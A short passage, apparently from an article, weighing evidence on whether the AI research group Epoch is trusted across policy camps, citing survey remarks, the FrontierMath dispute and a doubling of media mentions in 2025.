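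People who disagree about AI seem to trust Epoch's numbers. In a user survey, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that it was "highly trusted by all camps", at least among people who work on federal policy in Washington. This is weak evidence, because Epoch chose which responses to publish. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, had less reason to be polite, but he expressed great respect for the Mechanize founders' work at Epoch even while criticizing Mechanize. Sevilla has pointed out that two well-known forecasts of very rapid progress, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, rely heavily on Epoch's data, although he disagrees with both.

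During the FrontierMath dispute, one LessWrong reader predicted that people would stop trusting Epoch. Epoch's own count of notable mentions of its work in media and reports doubled in 2025, to 107. That increase doesn't rule out a loss of trust, because journalists and officials may keep citing an organization they trust less if hardly anyone else publishes the figures they need.
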